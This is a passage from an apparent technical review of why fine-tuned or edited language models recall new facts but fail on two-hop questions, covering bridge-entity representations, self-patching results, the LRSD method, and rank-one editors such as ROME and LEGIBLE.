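So the network links a directly to c instead of taking two steps. Lin and colleagues call this a shortcut, and their experiments suggest that standard GPT-2 models do much the same unless stronger regularisation brings the two forms of b together. LEGIBLE may work differently, since restoring the old bridge state removed most of its gains.

*Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves a similar result in another simplified setting. Without the identity examples, the two representations stay nearly at right angles and the model fails on two-hop questions. *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) reports that representations of the same bridge entity from different facts move closer together as a model learns to answer two-hop questions.

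The eight-layer model in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* shows the same development. Zhang and colleagues repeated the replacement of the bridge's state at many stages of training, and it began to preserve the right answer at about the time the model began to answer new two-hop questions. They also compared the bridge's state at layer 5 with the state at layer 1 when the model reads that entity as input. The cosine similarity was almost exactly 0 in the standard model and 0.81 in the version whose upper and lower layers share weights. On natural-language facts, a model with shared weights answered 66% to 79% of questions of the hardest types.

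These small models start with no link between a word as output and the same word as input. Pretrained models have one, since they can repeat a word from the prompt, and Lin and colleagues found that this ability develops during pretraining. Shi's results suggest that fine-tuning a new fact doesn't use that link.

### Memorised facts in the wrong layers

In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) attribute the same failure to where the new facts are located in the model. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 and Llama models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on biomedical and academic facts. The models knew at most about 6% of these facts before training. Afterward, they recalled at least 97% of them but answered only 5% to 18% of the questions that chained two of them.

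The paper's main tool, self-patching, resembles back-patching. It copies the hidden state at the named subject from one layer to another within the same question, trying every pair of layers. The table gives accuracy on chained biomedical questions after the best patch. The control uses the state for an unrelated fact.

| Model | No patch | Unrelated state | Own state | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
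| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 7.8% | 15.0% | 44.0% | 13.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 11.4% | 18.4% | 54.2% | 28.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.4% | 19.4% | 50.4% | 39.0% |

The control separates real repairs from luck, which earlier back-patching results didn't do. Here an unrelated state adds about 7 points, while the model's own state adds 36 to 43, so most of the gain comes from information the model already held.

The best patches moved states from early or late layers into the middle ones. Dai and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning stores facts in the early and late layers, away from the middle layers that combine them. Once the model recalls a fact, the training loss is close to zero, so further training does little to spread the fact. It is surprising that early states help, because they would reach the middle layers anyway. The layers in between may change the state into something less useful for the second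 hop, which would make this account similar to Shi's.

Their training method, LRSD (layer-wise representation self-distillation), adds a loss that pulls the subject's state at half depth towards the model's own state at three-quarter depth. It nearly doubled accuracy on chained questions in Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters and raised it by about 20% in two small Llama models. In Shi's test on the 213 *MQuAKE* questions, however, LRSD scored lower than fine-tuning in every model (23%, 11% and 25%) and changed most answers about related subjects.

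The two tests differ in ways that could explain this. Dai and colleagues trained the model on both facts in a chain, while in Shi's test the model already knew the second fact from pretraining. A late state that leads to the answer word may be a reasonable target when the model has to learn everything about an obscure gene, but a poor one when it already knows the bridge entity well. Shi also ran LRSD with a fixed weight, one edit at a time, and a different setting might have worked better.

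### How far this applies to rank-one edits

For first-hop edits, AlphaEdit's results suggest that an early rank-one edit avoids much of the problem that Shi found in fine-tuning. The remaining gap to LEGIBLE could come from the 29% of questions where the bridge stayed closer to the old entity at layer 24. Nobody has measured this distance after a ROME or MEMIT edit in GPT-J, where most of the other evidence comes from. That measurement would show whether the new bridge is missing in GPT-J, or present but with the new object outranking the right answer.

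One could add L_read to ROME's search for a value, since that search already sends gradients back through the later layers. But the key k\* doesn't depend on the relation, so a vector that makes "the capital of Spain" read as Hartford might also push "the currency of Spain" towards Hartford, and the model might no longer recall the euro. L_keep wouldn't prevent this, because it protects other subjects and not the edited subject's other relations. LoRA training changes many layers, including attention, so its edit can depend on the word "capital".

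For second-hop edits, the obstacle is the missing key for Spain. In principle, using LEGIBLE to rewrite the fact that Barcelona is in Spain could make its bridge state more like "Spain". But in Qwen2.5-7B, LEGIBLE changes the bridge state only from about layer 8 onward, at or above the layers that early edits use. It would also have to rewrite every fact that leads to Spain. Shi tried to find a general translation instead, by fitting a linear map from bridge states to the states for the same entities when the model reads them. The map didn't help with authors outside its training set.

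A deeper edit might suit this kind of bridge better. The deep edits of Zhang and colleagues worked only with keys from two-hop prompts. Shi's findings suggest another source for those keys, because the second hop works best when the bridge resembles the state the model forms when it reads the entity's name. An editor could take the key from a run in which the state for "Spain" replaces the bridge, which would avoid tying the edit to Barcelona. The edit would still take effect only if the model's own, imperfect bridges produced similar keys.
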